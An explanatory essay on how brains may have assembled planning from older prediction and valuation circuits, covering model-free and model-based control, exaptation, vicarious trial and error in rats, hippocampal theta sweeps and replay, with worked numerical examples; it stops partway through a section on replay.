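# How brains may have assembled planning from older circuits, and whether gradient training can do the same

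## What planning requires, and what it would mean to build it from older parts

Planning is choosing an action by predicting the outcomes of several possible actions and comparing their value. A chess player who works through three candidate moves is planning, and a rat that stops at a fork in a corridor and looks each way before going on may be planning too. The brain regions that seem to matter for planning also serve navigation, memory and habit learning, so some researchers suspect that evolution produced planning by connecting circuits that already made predictions and assigned values for other purposes. Some artificial neural networks have also learned to plan through gradient training, which adjusts all of a network's weights in small steps in the direction that most reduces its error or increases its reward. This raises the question of whether gradient training can also build planning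 from existing circuits.

To plan, an animal has to predict what each action leads to, value each predicted outcome according to what it wants at the moment, and choose an action. A *world model* is whatever in a brain or network predicts the next state from the present state and an action. A rat that knew every corridor of a maze but wanted nothing would have no reason to turn left rather than right. If it were hungry but had no world model, it would have to take a turn to find out where it led.

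Definitions of planning vary a little. *Spatial Learning and Action Planning in a Prefrontal Cortical Network Model* defines navigation planning as mentally evaluating alternative sequences of actions to infer the best route. Pereira, Godinho and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible route planning and rapid structure learning by mice in complex environments*, refer more loosely to predictive models used to evaluate and select actions. Both definitions exclude an animal that only repeats whatever worked last time.

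### Stored values and computed values

An animal can choose quite well without predicting anything. Under *model-free control*, it acts on stored action values learned from past reward. *Model-based control* instead uses a world model to compute values at the time of choice. The terms come from reinforcement learning, the mathematical study of how an agent learns from reward. *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual trade-off between them. Model-free control needs little computation but goes wrong when goals or surroundings change, while model-based control adapts quickly but needs more computation.

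Take a maze with two arms. The left arm holds food worth 4 units to a hungry rat and the right arm holds water worth 3. (The units are arbitrary.) After enough trips the rat's stored values have settled at 4 for left and 3 for right, and it goes left every time. Now the experimenter feeds the rat until food is worth only 1 to it. Suppose the rat always takes the arm with the higher stored value, and after each trip updates the value of the arm it visited by a standard rule:

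Q ← Q + 0.1(r − Q)

Here Q is the stored value, r is the reward the rat just received, and 0.1 is the learning rate. The difference r − Q is the *reward prediction error*, the amount by which the reward exceeded or fell short of the stored value.

| Trip after the meal | Stored value of left | Stored value of right | Rat with stored values | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 3.00 | left | right |
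| 2 | 3.70 | 3.00 | left | right |
| 3 | 3.43 | 3.00 | left | right |
| 4 | 3.19 | 3.00 | left | right |
| 5 | 2.97 | 3.00 | right | right |

After n trips to the left, the stored value is 1 + 3 × 0.9ⁿ, which first drops below 3 at n = 4. So the rat makes four trips for food it barely wants, and each gives it 2 units less than water would have. The planner switches at once because it predicts that left leads to food, values food at its current worth of 1, and compares that with 3 for water.

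A rat that plans computes the value of an arm by multiplying the probability of each outcome by what that outcome is worth now, then adding up the results. A rat that relies on a stored value has only one number, which combines probability and worth. If the food becomes less valuable, this rat can't update the food's worth separately, so it has to eat disappointing meals in that arm until the stored value falls.

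How long the mistake lasts depends on the learning rate. With a rate of 0.5 instead of 0.1, the stored value falls from 4 to 2.5 after one trip, and an observer who missed that trip could not tell the two rats apart.

Planning gets harder as the number of possible routes grows. A maze with two arms is easy, but one with ten two-way forks in a row has 1,024 routes, and with four options at each fork it has more than a million. *Models of morality* likewise notes that searching a decision tree can become intractable once the tree branches enough. An animal capable of both kinds of control therefore needs some form of *arbitration*, the process that sets how much each determines behaviour.

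### Telling a planner from a rat with good habits

Two classic behavioural tests exploit this difference. The American psychologist Edward Tolman studied *latent learning*: rats explored a maze with no reward in it, and the experimenter introduced food only later. The rats then reached the food with few errors. Stored values alone would not get them there. Every unrewarded trip leaves a value of zero where it was, since 0 + 0.1(0 − 0) = 0, so the exploring should have taught the rats nothing they could use. Tolman also observed, as Epstein, Patai and colleagues (2017), in *The cognitive map in humans*, recount, that rats trained on a roundabout route quickly took a more direct one when he blocked the familiar path. He concluded that they had knowledge of the kind a map gives. (Philosophers and psychologists often credit his paper on "cognitive maps" with breaking from behaviourism. Delmore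 (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that this reads later psychology back into it. The rats' behaviour is the same on either reading.)

*Outcome devaluation* is another version of the two-arm maze. An experimenter trains an animal to press a lever for food pellets, then makes the pellets unattractive by pairing them with illness or letting the animal eat its fill. The experimenter then tests the animal in *extinction*, meaning that the lever no longer delivers anything.

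The test depends on the lever delivering no food. In the maze version, both arms would be empty, so r would be 0 and the stored value of left would fall through 4, 3.6, 3.24 and 2.92 in sated and hungry rats alike. If the sated rat avoids the left arm from the start and the hungry rat does not, the sated rat must have predicted food in particular. A full rat may also just be sluggish, so it helps to devalue one food and leave another alone. Animals press less for the devalued food after moderate training, but after extensive training they can keep pressing despite the change, which researchers usually take to mean that control has passed to habit.

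Devaluation is a clean test, but it yields little data because only the trials before new learning sets in are informative. Researchers turned to tasks with several steps and frequently changing rewards to get more. Pereira and colleagues point out that an animal trained for a long time on such a task can learn to recognise the task's few configurations and attach a habit to each, which produces behaviour that looks very like planning. They had direct evidence of mice doing this in one of their own earlier tasks.

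Their alternative is a maze of 36 towers joined by removable walkways. A light marks a randomly chosen tower as the goal on each trial, and the dataset covers 59,651 journeys. In the layouts the researchers selected by computer, the shortest route often begins by leading away from the goal. The second group of eight mice chose the shortest-path option well above chance at junctions where heading straight for the light would have been wrong, and did so on their first day in each of the two computer-selected layouts. A learner relying on stored values would need a separate value for every move at every tower for each of the 36 goals, so habit is a poor explanation for such early success. But this doesn't show that mice compare imagined routes. A mouse with a good sense of the distances between towers along the walkways could choose the best next step each time without simulating a path.

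### The brain regions involved

The *hippocampus*, which in humans lies deep in the temporal lobe, is the leading candidate for the map. Many of its neurons are *place cells*, each of which fires when the animal is in one part of its environment. Epstein and colleagues note that in human brain-imaging studies, the hippocampus responds when people take shortcuts or work out new routes.

Two patterns of hippocampal activity matter for planning. The *theta rhythm* is an oscillation of about eight cycles per second that occurs while an animal moves and looks around. Within one cycle, place cells can fire in an order that sweeps along a path, including the path ahead of a rat hesitating at a fork. *Sharp-wave ripples* are brief high-frequency events during rest or sleep in which a large share of hippocampal neurons fire together. Most *replay* occurs during these ripples. In replay, place cells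 fire in an order that traces a path through a known environment, much faster than the animal could run it.

The *striatum*, a large structure beneath the cortex, helps turn expected reward into action. One part of it, the caudate, is active when people follow a familiar route as a fixed series of responses. Fermin, Yoshida and colleagues (2016), in *Model-based action planning involves cortico-cerebellar and basal ganglia networks*, also link planning to the basal ganglia, a group of structures that includes the striatum, so the whole striatum should not be treated as a habit system.

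*Dopamine* is a chemical messenger that midbrain neurons release into the striatum and elsewhere. On the standard theory, short bursts of dopamine activity carry the reward prediction error, the r − Q term in the update rule. This theory gives a fairly detailed account of how circuits carry out model-free control, but *Goal-Directed Decision Making with Spiking Neurons* notes that much less is known about how they carry out model-based control.

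The *orbitofrontal cortex*, just above the eye sockets, contains neurons whose activity tracks the value of particular expected outcomes. The orbitofrontal cortex, the striatum and the dopamine system make up most of the *valuation circuit*, whose activity tracks expected reward. The *medial prefrontal cortex*, on the inner faces of the frontal lobes, connects to the hippocampus and the striatum, and researchers associate it with goals and the choice of strategy.

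### Exaptation and the assembly claim

*Exaptation* (Gould and Vrba, 1982) introduced that word for a feature that now raises fitness but that natural selection did not build for its current role. Gould and Vrba reserved "adaptation" for features that selection did build for their current role. Their best-known example is feathers. In one common scenario, feathers first kept small dinosaurs warm, then larger feathers on the arms helped them catch insects, and feathers supported flight only later. Gould and Vrba wanted the right terms to describe this scenario, but did not vouch for it. An exaptation can start out as an adaptation for something else or as a by-product with no function.

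The *assembly claim* is that planning arose by connecting prediction and valuation circuits that already served other purposes. If it is right, the circuits are exaptations for planning, and the connection between them is new.

In *Cognition from the Body-Brain Partnership*, Buzsáki and Tingley (2023) propose that early hippocampal circuits helped regulate the body by predicting its internal states, and that animals later used the same circuits to explore their surroundings. In their account, once the circuits could run without driving the muscles, the imaginary journeys they produced became memory and planning. They offer this as a hypothesis, and it concerns how brains predict outcomes much more than how they value them. *The Neuroscience of Spatial Navigation and the Relationship to Artificial Intelligence* reports a narrower proposal by Buzsáki and Moser, that hippocampal memory evolved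 from mechanisms for tracking landmarks and the body's own movements.

One objection to all such claims comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that every adaptation is an exaptation if one goes back far enough, since evolution never starts from scratch. *Adaptations, Exaptations, and Spandrels* (Buss et al., 1998) partly concedes this but replies that the distinction is one of degree, and that it is informative to know how far a new function builds on an older structure. That seems right. Nobody doubts that planning animals descended from animals that had neurons but did not plan, so the assembly claim has content only if much of the present machinery was already working before planning began and selection rebuilt comparatively little of it afterwards.

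Some rebuilding is certain when an older part takes on a new use. Gould and Vrba expected any complex feature to mix exaptations with "secondary adaptations" that follow each change of use. For example, the arrangement of bones in a four-legged animal's limb is an exaptation for walking on land, but many details of shape and muscle evolved later, for walking.

The main rival to the assembly claim is that the parts and their connection evolved together for planning. On this view, some ancestor gained a little from looking ahead, and selection then shaped the map, values and link as a set. A case for exaptation cannot rest on plausibility. Andrews and colleagues argue in *Adaptationism, exaptationism, and evolutionary behavioral science* that it requires considering, testing and rejecting the hypothesis that selection built the trait for its present function. Buss and colleagues add that anyone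 proposing an exaptation should name the original trait, the process that gave it a new use, and the new function. As of 1998, they could find no empirical discovery about humans that had come from thinking in terms of exaptation, though they allowed that one hypothesis about speech was testable.

### Four tests

The assembly claim can do better than that record only if it exposes itself to evidence. Four conditions should hold if it is true:

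1. The parts existed before planning did.
2. Each part still does other work.
3. Anatomists can find a connection between the parts, and cutting it harms planning while sparing the parts.
4. A partial connection already pays.

The order of appearance best distinguishes the assembly claim from its rival. Gould and Vrba wrote that a small running dinosaur with feathers, ancestral to birds, would show that early feathers were exaptations for flight, and paleontologists have since found many feathered dinosaurs. Circuits do not fossilise, so researchers have to compare living species. Buzsáki and Tingley point to sharp-wave ripples in the hippocampal counterparts of lizards and fish, which suggests that ripples are older than the mammalian neocortex. The assembly claim also requires evidence that early animals with ripples did not plan, and it is hard to show that an animal, let alone its ancestor,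 lacks an ability.

The fact that a planning circuit also does other work today is much weaker evidence than it seems that planning borrowed the circuit. Female spotted hyenas have genitals that closely resemble the male's, and the animals sniff them in a greeting ceremony. The zoologist Hans Kruuk inferred that the organs had evolved for the ceremony. Gould and Vrba proposed instead that they were a by-product of high levels of male hormones and were only later used in greeting. The current uses of a brain circuit likewise don't show which use came first. Buzsáki and Tingley describe evidence that hippocampal ripples lower glucose levels in the body, and they think regulating blood chemistry is closer to the original function. But selection could equally have built the hippocampus for planning, with glucose control added later. A lack of other uses would still count against the claim of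 borrowing, since it would be hard to describe a circuit used only for planning as borrowed.

Under the cutting condition, a well-fed rat in the two-arm maze should still be able to find its way to either arm after the cut, and should still take the water when offered food and water side by side. But when it has to choose an arm, it should go left four times, because its knowledge of where left leads is no longer connected to its knowledge of what food is worth. Daw and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, cite lesion data suggesting that model-based and model-free systems can each function in isolation. This gives some reason to expect separable systems, although the split is between two kinds of control, not between map and value. Even a perfect result would be better evidence about present wiring than about history, because parts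 that evolved together may also be cleanly separable.

The last condition goes back to an objection that the biologist St. George Mivart raised against Darwin in 1871. He asked what use there is in the beginning of a useful structure, or, as Gould and Vrba put it, in 5% of a wing. Buss and colleagues state that each intermediate form has to be fitter than the one before it, and that selection cannot pass through much less fit forms to reach a better design.

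The maze gives a toy example of how planning can be useful before it is complete. Suppose the rat chooses by a weighted average in which the planner's value has weight w and the stored value has weight 1 − w. With w = 0, it wastes four trips after the meal. With w = 0.1 it wastes three, with w = 0.2 it wastes two, and with any w above one third it switches at once. Even a weak connection therefore saves the rat some trips in this maze. The calculation ignores the resources needed to grow and run the connection, and it assumes that the map is right. A rat whose map had the arms reversed would do worse by using it. The result also doesn't favour the assembly claim over its rival, because under either claim planning had to evolve through the same small steps.

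### Evolution, development and learning

The word "connecting" can refer to events on three timescales. Over evolution, selection changes the genes that guide the building of circuits. During development, those genes, together with the brain's own activity and early experience, wire up each animal's brain. Within a life, learning alters the strength of existing connections. Learning sets the rat's stored values of 4 and 3, but it doesn't create the fibres between the rat's hippocampus and striatum.

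Reading shows how easily evolution and learning can be confused. It relies heavily on vision and language, older abilities joined for a new purpose. But Buss and colleagues note that reading is presumably too recent for natural selection to have joined them, and they credit existing human psychological mechanisms instead. An adult's brain might look much the same whichever process joined them. Similarly, if the link between map and value grows stronger as a rat learns a maze, that is evidence about learning. It doesn't show when the link first appeared or what it was for.

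How much ordinary development and learning can do within a lifetime affects how much evolution had to do. If they can make two circuits work together once some fibres run between them, selection needed to supply only the rough route, and each young animal could work out the details. If the connection works only with precise wiring that experience cannot provide, selection had to find that wiring step by step, and the condition that a partial connection must benefit the animal becomes much harder to meet.

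## Rats that pause and look at a choice point

A rat that comes to a fork in a maze sometimes stops and turns its head towards one arm, then the other, and may repeat this several times before it sets off. In 1938 the psychologist Karl Muenzinger named this behaviour *vicarious trial and error* (VTE), because the rat seems to try the options without taking either. He connected VTE with learning, and a year later Tolman described how it changed with practice in rats that had to tell a black curtain from a white one. *The neural substrates of deliberative decision making* (Bett, Allison and colleagues, 2012) recounts that the rats showed little VTE at first, a lot while they were learning the difference, and little again once they knew it well.

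Rats may pause most in the middle of learning because they plan only when planning is worth the effort. At first, a rat doesn't know that the curtains matter, so it has nothing to compare. After enough practice, it can rely on a stored value for each curtain. But a rat would also pause most in the middle of learning if it were merely unsure, or if it were taking a closer look at the curtains.

Bett and colleagues counted VTEs by eye, scoring one each time a rat facing one alley turned to face the other. *Vicarious Trial-and-Error Is Enhanced During Deliberation in Human Virtual Navigation* (Huynh, Alstatt and colleagues, 2021) describes a finer measure that researchers can use if they have tracking data. They add up every change in the direction of the head's movement, whether left or right. A rat that makes a smooth left turn at a junction scores 90 degrees. A rat that turns 60 degrees left,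 120 right and 150 left ends up facing the same way (60 − 120 + 150 = 90) but scores 330 (60 + 120 + 150). The score separates hesitant turns from smooth ones without relying on an observer's judgment. It doesn't show why the rat hesitated, and a rat startled by a noise could score just as high.

### Sweeps ahead of the rat

Adam Johnson and David Redish linked VTE to activity in the hippocampus in *Neural ensembles in CA3 transiently encode paths forward of the animal at a decision point* (2007). They recorded groups of place cells in CA3, a subregion of the hippocampus, while rats ran through a maze made of several T-junctions. Researchers can estimate a location from the combined firing of many place cells, a method known as *decoding*. The decoded location usually stays close to the rat. But when rats paused and looked about at the junction where a wrong turn had the worst consequences,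 the decoded location moved ahead of them, first down one arm and then down the other. It moved ahead of the rats more than behind them, so the cells were not just repeating the path the rat had taken to get there.

As an example of decoding, suppose cell L fires 10 times a second in the left arm and once a second everywhere else, and cell R does the same for the right arm. In a window of 50 milliseconds, L fires once and R does not fire. If spikes arrive at random at these average rates, the probability of that result is 0.288 for the left arm, 0.045 for the stem of the T and 0.029 for the right arm. If all three places were equally likely beforehand, dividing each probability by the sum of the three gives 80% for the left arm, 12% for the stem and 8% for the right arm. The decoded location is the left arm, even if the rat is standing on the stem. This method can only return places the rat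 has visited, because the researchers have no measured firing rates for anywhere else.

The sweeps looked like the first step of planning, and they happened while the rat paused at the choice point, where planning would be useful. But a decoded sweep down the left arm is not evidence of the other steps, because it doesn't show that the rat put a value on what was there or that the sweep affected its choice.

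### How place cells fire in order

Sweeps like these depend on the order in which place cells fire within a single theta cycle. Drieu and Zugaro (2019), in *Hippocampal Sequences During Exploration*, explain where this order comes from. When a rat enters the area where a place cell fires, the cell fires late in each theta cycle. As the rat crosses the area, the cell fires earlier and earlier in the cycle, until it fires near the beginning as the rat leaves. This shift is called *phase precession*.

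For example, three place cells might cover overlapping stretches of a straight track. Cell A fires when the rat is between 0 and 40 cm, cell B between 15 and 55 cm, and cell C between 30 and 70 cm. A rat at 35 cm is about to leave A's area, is halfway through B's and has just entered C's. A therefore fires early in the cycle, B in the middle and C late. The order A, B, C traces a path from just behind the rat to just ahead of it, and the sequence takes about an eighth of a second. A rat running at 30 cm per second would need one second to get from the middle of A's area to the middle of C's. This kind of ordered burst is called a *theta sequence*.

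A difference in rhythm may be enough to produce phase precession. In the oldest model, a place cell oscillates slightly faster than theta while the rat is in the cell's area. If theta runs at 8 cycles per second and the cell at 9, the cell gains about 14 milliseconds, or 40 degrees of phase, on each cycle. After four or five cycles it has moved about 180 degrees, the typical shift on one pass. Drieu and Zugaro caution that no model accounts for everything, and that different cells may need some coordination to produce an orderly sequence. They also think the sequences help form memories. Cells for successive places fire within tens of milliseconds of each other, close enough for the connections between them to strengthen.

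Kay and colleagues (2020) found that theta sequences can switch between options in rats that had to alternate between the left and right arms of a maze to get food. According to the summary by Nakano, Barry and Clopath (2026) in *Decoding Medial Entorhinal Cortical Dynamics Produces Planning‐Like Alternations in Hippocampal theta Sequences*, theta sequences swept towards both arms as the rats approached the decision point. The sweeps alternated between the arms from one theta cycle to the next, so at eight cycles a second each arm would come up four times a second. They did not predict which arm the rat took, so it is unclear whether the rat used them. They could still be part of planning, since a planner also has to consider the option it rejects.

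### VTE after damage to the hippocampus

If VTE depended on hippocampal sweeps, destroying the hippocampus should abolish it. Bett and colleagues tested this with a maze that forked twice and ended in four boxes. One box contained food the rat could reach, and the others had food under a metal grate, so the rat could not rely on smell. The experimenters moved the reachable food after the rat had found it and made nine more trips. They trained the rats to 80% correct before surgery, then injected a toxin into the hippocampus of one group and gave the other group a sham operation. Six rats with damage and five without completed the tests. The toxin destroyed about 82% of the cells in the upper (dorsal) hippocampus and 38% in the lower (ventral) part. After surgery the rats also had to jump a 14 cm gap to reach a box, so mistakes took more effort.

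The damaged rats chose the wrong box more often, both before and after they had first found the food. They still showed VTE, and averaged over all trials, the amount differed clearly between the two groups only in the first of 16 sessions. But intact rats looked back and forth more before they had found the food than afterwards, when they often ran straight to the right box. Damaged rats showed little VTE at either stage. The evidence that VTE changed differently in the two groups is fairly weak, because Bett and colleagues found a significant drop in the five intact rats and no significant drop in the six damaged ones, but did not report a direct test of whether the drops differed.

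The same rats then learned to choose between a black and a white curtain, whose positions the experimenters kept switching. Hippocampal damage had no detectable effect on accuracy or VTE. Both groups looked back and forth a lot in the early sessions and very little by the eighth. When the experimenters added a third, grey curtain, VTE rose and accuracy fell, even though the correct curtain had not changed.

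So rats can look back and forth without most of their hippocampus. An earlier experiment had found a temporary loss of VTE on a curtain task, but it used electric current, which may have damaged tissue beyond the hippocampus. Bett and colleagues' two tasks are also hard to compare directly, because the rats learned the spatial task before surgery and the curtain task afterwards, and all of them did the curtain task second. Some ventral hippocampus also survived, although the rats with the most ventral damage did better on the curtain task than those with the least.

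Papale and colleagues (2016) recorded sharp-wave ripples while rats were at the reward site and compared them with VTE at the choice point. Ripples were less frequent just after VTE, and a rise in the ripple rate predicted less VTE later. When the researchers disrupted ripples, VTE increased. One interpretation is that rats hesitate at the choice point while they are uncertain, and that ripples become more common as their behaviour settles. The disruption experiment suggests that ripples also help behaviour settle, but if the disruption impaired a rat's memory, the rat might hesitate more simply because it was less sure where to go.

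### Looking, wavering or deliberating

A rat may turn its head to see something. This is an obvious explanation in the curtain task, because the rat has to find out which side the correct curtain is on. It works less well for the four boxes, since nothing visible at the fork showed which box had accessible food, though looking around could still have helped the rats work out where they were. Bett and colleagues suggest that animals may show VTE for several reasons, only some of which involve weighing up places. That fits the lesion results, because a rat can compare two curtains in front of it without predicting anything it can't see.

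A rat may also choose where to go in order to learn something. Johnson, Varberg and colleagues (2012), in *The hippocampus and exploration*, propose that the hippocampus helps animals work out where they would gain the most information. They describe an experiment in which rats in an E-shaped maze preferred the arm leading to the object they had seen less recently, although they couldn't see either object from the choice point. Damage to the fornix, a bundle of fibres that connects the hippocampus to other regions, impaired this preference, but not when the objects were visible.

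The four-box maze shows how hard it is to tell curiosity from a search for food. At the start, each box has a one in four chance of holding the food, and checking any box gives an average of 0.81 bits of information. If the first box has no food, checking it again gives no information, while checking any of the other three gives an average of 0.92 bits. Once the rat has found the food, checking any box gives no more information. A rat seeking information would have a reason to deliberate before finding the food but not after, and intact rats did show more VTE before finding it. But a hungry rat would behave the same way, because the boxes that might be informative are also the ones that might hold food. Whether it valued information or food, a rat that compared what it expected to find in each box would be planning.

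Indecision is harder to distinguish from deliberation. In the two-arm maze with food and water, the stored values after the meal were 4.00 and 3.00 on the first trip but 3.19 and 3.00 on the fourth. A rat that relied on stored values might well waver on the fourth trip because the values were so close, without predicting anything. So more VTE before close decisions doesn't prove that a rat is planning.

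Redish's laboratory has studied close decisions with the Restaurant Row task, in which a rodent runs around a square track with a different flavour of food at each corner. At each corner, the animal learns how long it would have to wait for the food and can accept the offer or move on. Rats and mice show the most VTE when the wait is close to the longest they will accept for that flavour. Huynh and colleagues report that in mice, VTE was also associated with a higher chance of skipping a bad offer. This somewhat favours deliberation over aimless wavering, but a pause also gives the animal more time to register the offer. Bett and colleagues found more VTE on trials where rats made errors than on the trials just before or after. Hard trials could cause both the hesitation and the errors.

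Sweis, Thomas and Redish (2018), in *Mice learn to avoid regret*, followed 31 mice on this task for 70 days. The pitch of a tone gave the delay, so the mice didn't need to look around to find it. When they first faced delays of up to 30 seconds, the mice accepted most offers and then often gave up partway through the wait. Within about two weeks they brought their food intake back up by running more laps and giving up sooner. Later they shifted to what Sweis and colleagues describe as deliberation and planning, which prevented changes of mind without increasing the rate of reward. So practice doesn't always replace deliberation with habit. But four flavours and 30 delays, counted in whole seconds, make only 120 combinations, and in 70 days a mouse could learn and store values for many of them.

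People behave similarly in a virtual version. Huynh and colleagues had more than 300 participants steer around a square track on a computer. At each corner, participants saw an offer of a reward after a stated delay. The reward was a short video, such as one of kittens or bike accidents, or candy in another version. Participants took longer to decide when the delay was close to the longest they would usually accept, and they were more likely to stop or change direction first. The delay was already on the screen, so curiosity about it probably doesn't explain the extra turning. But the experiment doesn't separate deliberation from indecision, and turning a virtual viewpoint only approximates a rat turning its head. Huynh and colleagues also describe a study by Santos-Pata and Verschure, who used another virtual maze and found that VTE-like head movements were most common early in learning,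 at a decision point where mistakes had significant consequences.

### Sweeps in rats with nothing to choose

Vollan, Gardner and colleagues (2025), in *Left–right-alternating theta sweeps in entorhinal–hippocampal maps of space*, found similar sweeps in rats that were just looking for crumbs. This made the sweeps less convincing as evidence of deliberation, though they had seemed better evidence than the head movements. The team recorded from 16 rats in an open box 1.5 metres square. Most of the cells were in or next to the medial entorhinal cortex, which is a major source of input to the hippocampus and contains *grid cells*. Each grid cell fires at many places arranged in a regular hexagonal pattern.

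In theta cycles with a detectable sweep, the decoded location moved outwards from the rat in a straight line for about 22 cm. It went about 24 degrees to one side of the rat's head direction, and on the next cycle it usually went to the other side. About 80% of sets of three successive sweeps alternated sides, compared with 61% in shuffled data. Place cells in the hippocampus showed the same sweeps about 19 milliseconds later.

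The alternation continued in darkness and during REM sleep. On raised tracks, the sweeps went over the edge into places where the rat had never been. Vollan and colleagues could detect this because a grid cell's hexagonal pattern continues predictably beyond the area a rat has explored. Earlier researchers had matched activity only to places the rats had visited, so sweeps into empty space could have shown up in their data as sweeps along the maze arms.

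If a rat is on the stem of a T-maze, 10 cm before the junction and facing straight ahead, a sweep of 22.5 cm at 24 degrees to the left ends off the track, about 11 cm past the middle of the crossbar and 9 cm to the left. The nearest point on the track is 9 cm along the left arm, so a decoder limited to positions on the track will tend to place the sweep there. The next sweep goes to the right, and the decoder places it in the right arm. The rat would appear to be considering its two options in turn, even if it wasn't.

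Nakano and colleagues simulated this with many place cells and got alternating sweeps down the two arms. They then analysed recordings that Vollan and colleagues had made from one rat in an M-shaped maze. The sweeps alternated at the decision point, but also on return trips, when the correct turn was always the same, and at corners with only one way to go. Matching activity in and around the entorhinal cortex came roughly 35 milliseconds before the hippocampal activity. Nakano and colleagues also predicted that the cells for the arms would be most active a little before the rat got very close to the junction, because from there straight sweeps would overshoot the arms. They found this in 21 cells, though only just above the usual threshold for significance. These data show that the simpler explanation can work, but because they all come from one rat, we can't tell from them how often it does.

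This explanation seriously weakens the case for reading Kay and colleagues' alternation as deliberation, because their rats, like this one, were running towards a fork. It applies less directly to Johnson and Redish's sweeps, which occurred while rats paused. Vollan and colleagues counted sweeps only when rats were moving faster than 15 cm per second, and found that alternation became weaker at lower speeds. But ordinary sweeps also turn with the head. If a rat turned its head 60 degrees to the left, sweeps 24 degrees to either side of that direction would point 36 and 84 degrees left, roughly towards the left arm. Looking down each arm in turn could therefore be enough to produce sweeps down both.

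The alternation does not require any comparison of options either. Vollan and colleagues simulated an agent that aimed each sweep wherever earlier sweeps had covered least, and it settled into alternating between left and right. *A systems model of alternating theta sweeps via firing rate adaptation* (2025) attributes the pattern to adaptation, in which neurons that have just fired become temporarily less responsive, so the neurons for the other side have an advantage on the next cycle.

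### Sweeps towards a goal

Three experiments published in 2026 show that sweeps can also depend on what a rat is pursuing. In *Adaptive modulation of theta sweeps in the brain's navigation circuit* (Vollan, Schellenberger and colleagues, 2026), rats chased food hanging from a string. *New findings begin to resolve theta sweep debate* (Mesa, 2026) reports that the sweeps narrowed and pointed at the food, even when the rat couldn't reach it. When a rat lost track of the food, its sweeps turned towards the food's new position before its head did. *The Brain's Searchlight* (Norwegian SciTech News, 2026) raises the more mundane possibility that the brain was just preparing to turn the body, with the head following a moment later.

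In an experiment by Neil Burgess and his colleagues, rats crossed a honeycomb of small platforms to reach food, and the experimenters raised some platforms so that a rat couldn't always move in the direction it wanted. Burgess told Mesa that the sweeps still seemed to go towards the goal. That is harder to explain if the sweeps signal the next movement, because they should then have pointed to a platform the rat could step onto.

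In the third experiment, rats either searched for water at random or learned three locations where they could find it. *Goal-directed hippocampal theta sweeps during memory-guided navigation* reports that goal-directed sweeps developed with learning and predicted the rats' upcoming routes to remembered goals. These sweeps occurred among the left-right sweeps rather than replacing them.

Redish told Mesa that, in the current theory, goal-directed sweeps are "some sort of planning" signal. That claim is too strong under a strict definition of planning, because a sweep towards the food may only indicate a goal the rat has already chosen. Sweeps to several options that changed with the value of each would be better evidence. Nakano and colleagues cite work by Comrie and colleagues that comes closer to this. Hippocampal activity representing alternatives, including places far from the rat, changed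 as rules and rewards changed within a session. Straight sweeps through nearby space would not easily produce this pattern.

Nakano and colleagues propose a maze shaped like an F, with both choice arms on the right of the stem. If sweeps alternated between the two arms, a fixed left-right rhythm could not fully explain them. If sweeps still alternated between left and right, the left ones would point away from both arms, and the next step would be to check whether rats chose worse than they do in a T-maze. Worse choices would suggest that the brain normally uses the alternation, even if planning doesn't produce it.

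### What a general sampler means for the assembly claim

If planning was assembled from older circuits, each part of the planning system should also do other work, and a circuit that samples nearby space during foraging fits this well. Vollan and colleagues suggest that sweeps help link neighbouring places into a map without the animal having to walk every path between them. This could benefit even an animal that never planned. Selection could then have added a way to steer some sweeps towards places the animal wanted to reach. This could have happened gradually, because goal-directed sweeps can occur among ordinary ones without replacing them.

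The recordings fit the opposite order equally well. The sweeps may have evolved to guide animals to goals, and the left-right alternation may be what the circuit does when there is no goal. Activity during REM sleep doesn't settle this, since a circuit can keep running in sleep whatever it first evolved to do. Better evidence would be a living species whose sweeps alternate but never turn towards a goal, especially one from a lineage that split off early.

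An ordinary sweep also isn't enough for planning. It passes through walls and over the edges of tracks, so it doesn't predict where any available move would take the rat. If planning began with a circuit for sampling space, evolution had to add knowledge of where an animal can go and the value of what it would find there.

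## Replay of routes during rest, and whether it guides the next choice

Replay can follow routes that an animal could really take, unlike ordinary theta sweeps, which pass through walls. Widloski and Foster (2022), in *Flexible rerouting of hippocampal replay sequences around changing barriers*, recorded rats in an arena and found that replayed paths changed course when the barriers changed. Replay seems well suited to working out a route, since it happens while a rat is standing still and sometimes just before it sets off. But many researchers think that replay mainly preserves memories and has little effect on what the rat does next, because rats also replay paths they have just run, places they haven't visited for a while and places they can see but not reach.

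### How researchers find a replayed route

To find replay, researchers pick out sharp-wave ripples, or other short bursts of place-cell firing, and decode the location in very short time windows. If the decoded location moves along a path, the event may be replay. According to *A hidden Markov model for decoding and the analysis of replay*, hippocampal replay runs about 20 times faster than the original behaviour. A rat running at 50 cm per second takes two seconds to cover a metre, so replay of that metre would last about a tenth of a second.

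Some sequences will match a path by luck. Five place cells that each fire once can fire in 120 orders. Two of these match a straight track perfectly, one in each direction, so one random burst in 60 would look like replay. With ten cells, the chance falls to about one in 1.8 million. Real sequences are rarely perfect, so researchers scramble the data many times, for example by swapping the cells' labels, and check how often the scrambled data match a path equally well. But scrambling also breaks up groups of cells that tend to fire together for other reasons, so a sequence can beat the scrambled versions partly because of those groups.

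In *forward replay*, place cells fire in the order the animal passed through their areas. *Reverse replay*, in which they fire in the opposite order, is common while an animal is consuming a reward. In *preplay*, the sequence occurs before the animal has ever entered the environment. Zhou, Kahana and Schapiro (2026) note in *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation* that many researchers see reverse replay as a way to spread the value of a reward back along the path that led to it.

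Suppose a rat runs through places A, B and C and finds food worth 4 just past C. All three places start with a value of 0, and during replay each one takes the value of whatever comes after it. In forward order, A copies B's value of 0, B copies C's value of 0, and C gets 4. It takes two more replays for A's value to rise above 0. In reverse order, C gets 4, B copies C, and A copies B, so all three places have a value of 4 after one replay.

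### Sequences that reached home before the rat did

Pfeiffer and Foster (2013), in *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, trained four rats to return to one place from many starting points in an arena two metres square with 36 wells. A rat found liquid chocolate at its home well, then had to search for more at a well it couldn't predict, then could return home for another helping. The home well changed each day. In the first 19 trials of a day, every search ended at a different well, so each trip home had a new combination of start and end. Rats took shorter routes to the home well than to the unpredictable ones, which Pfeiffer and Foster took as evidence that the rats remembered where home was.

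The researchers recorded between 103 and 250 active neurons at a time over two days per rat. They found 2,028 sequences that were long and smooth enough to count. These lasted about 104 milliseconds on average, covered between 40 cm and 2 metres, and mostly coincided with ripples. All passed the scrambling tests.

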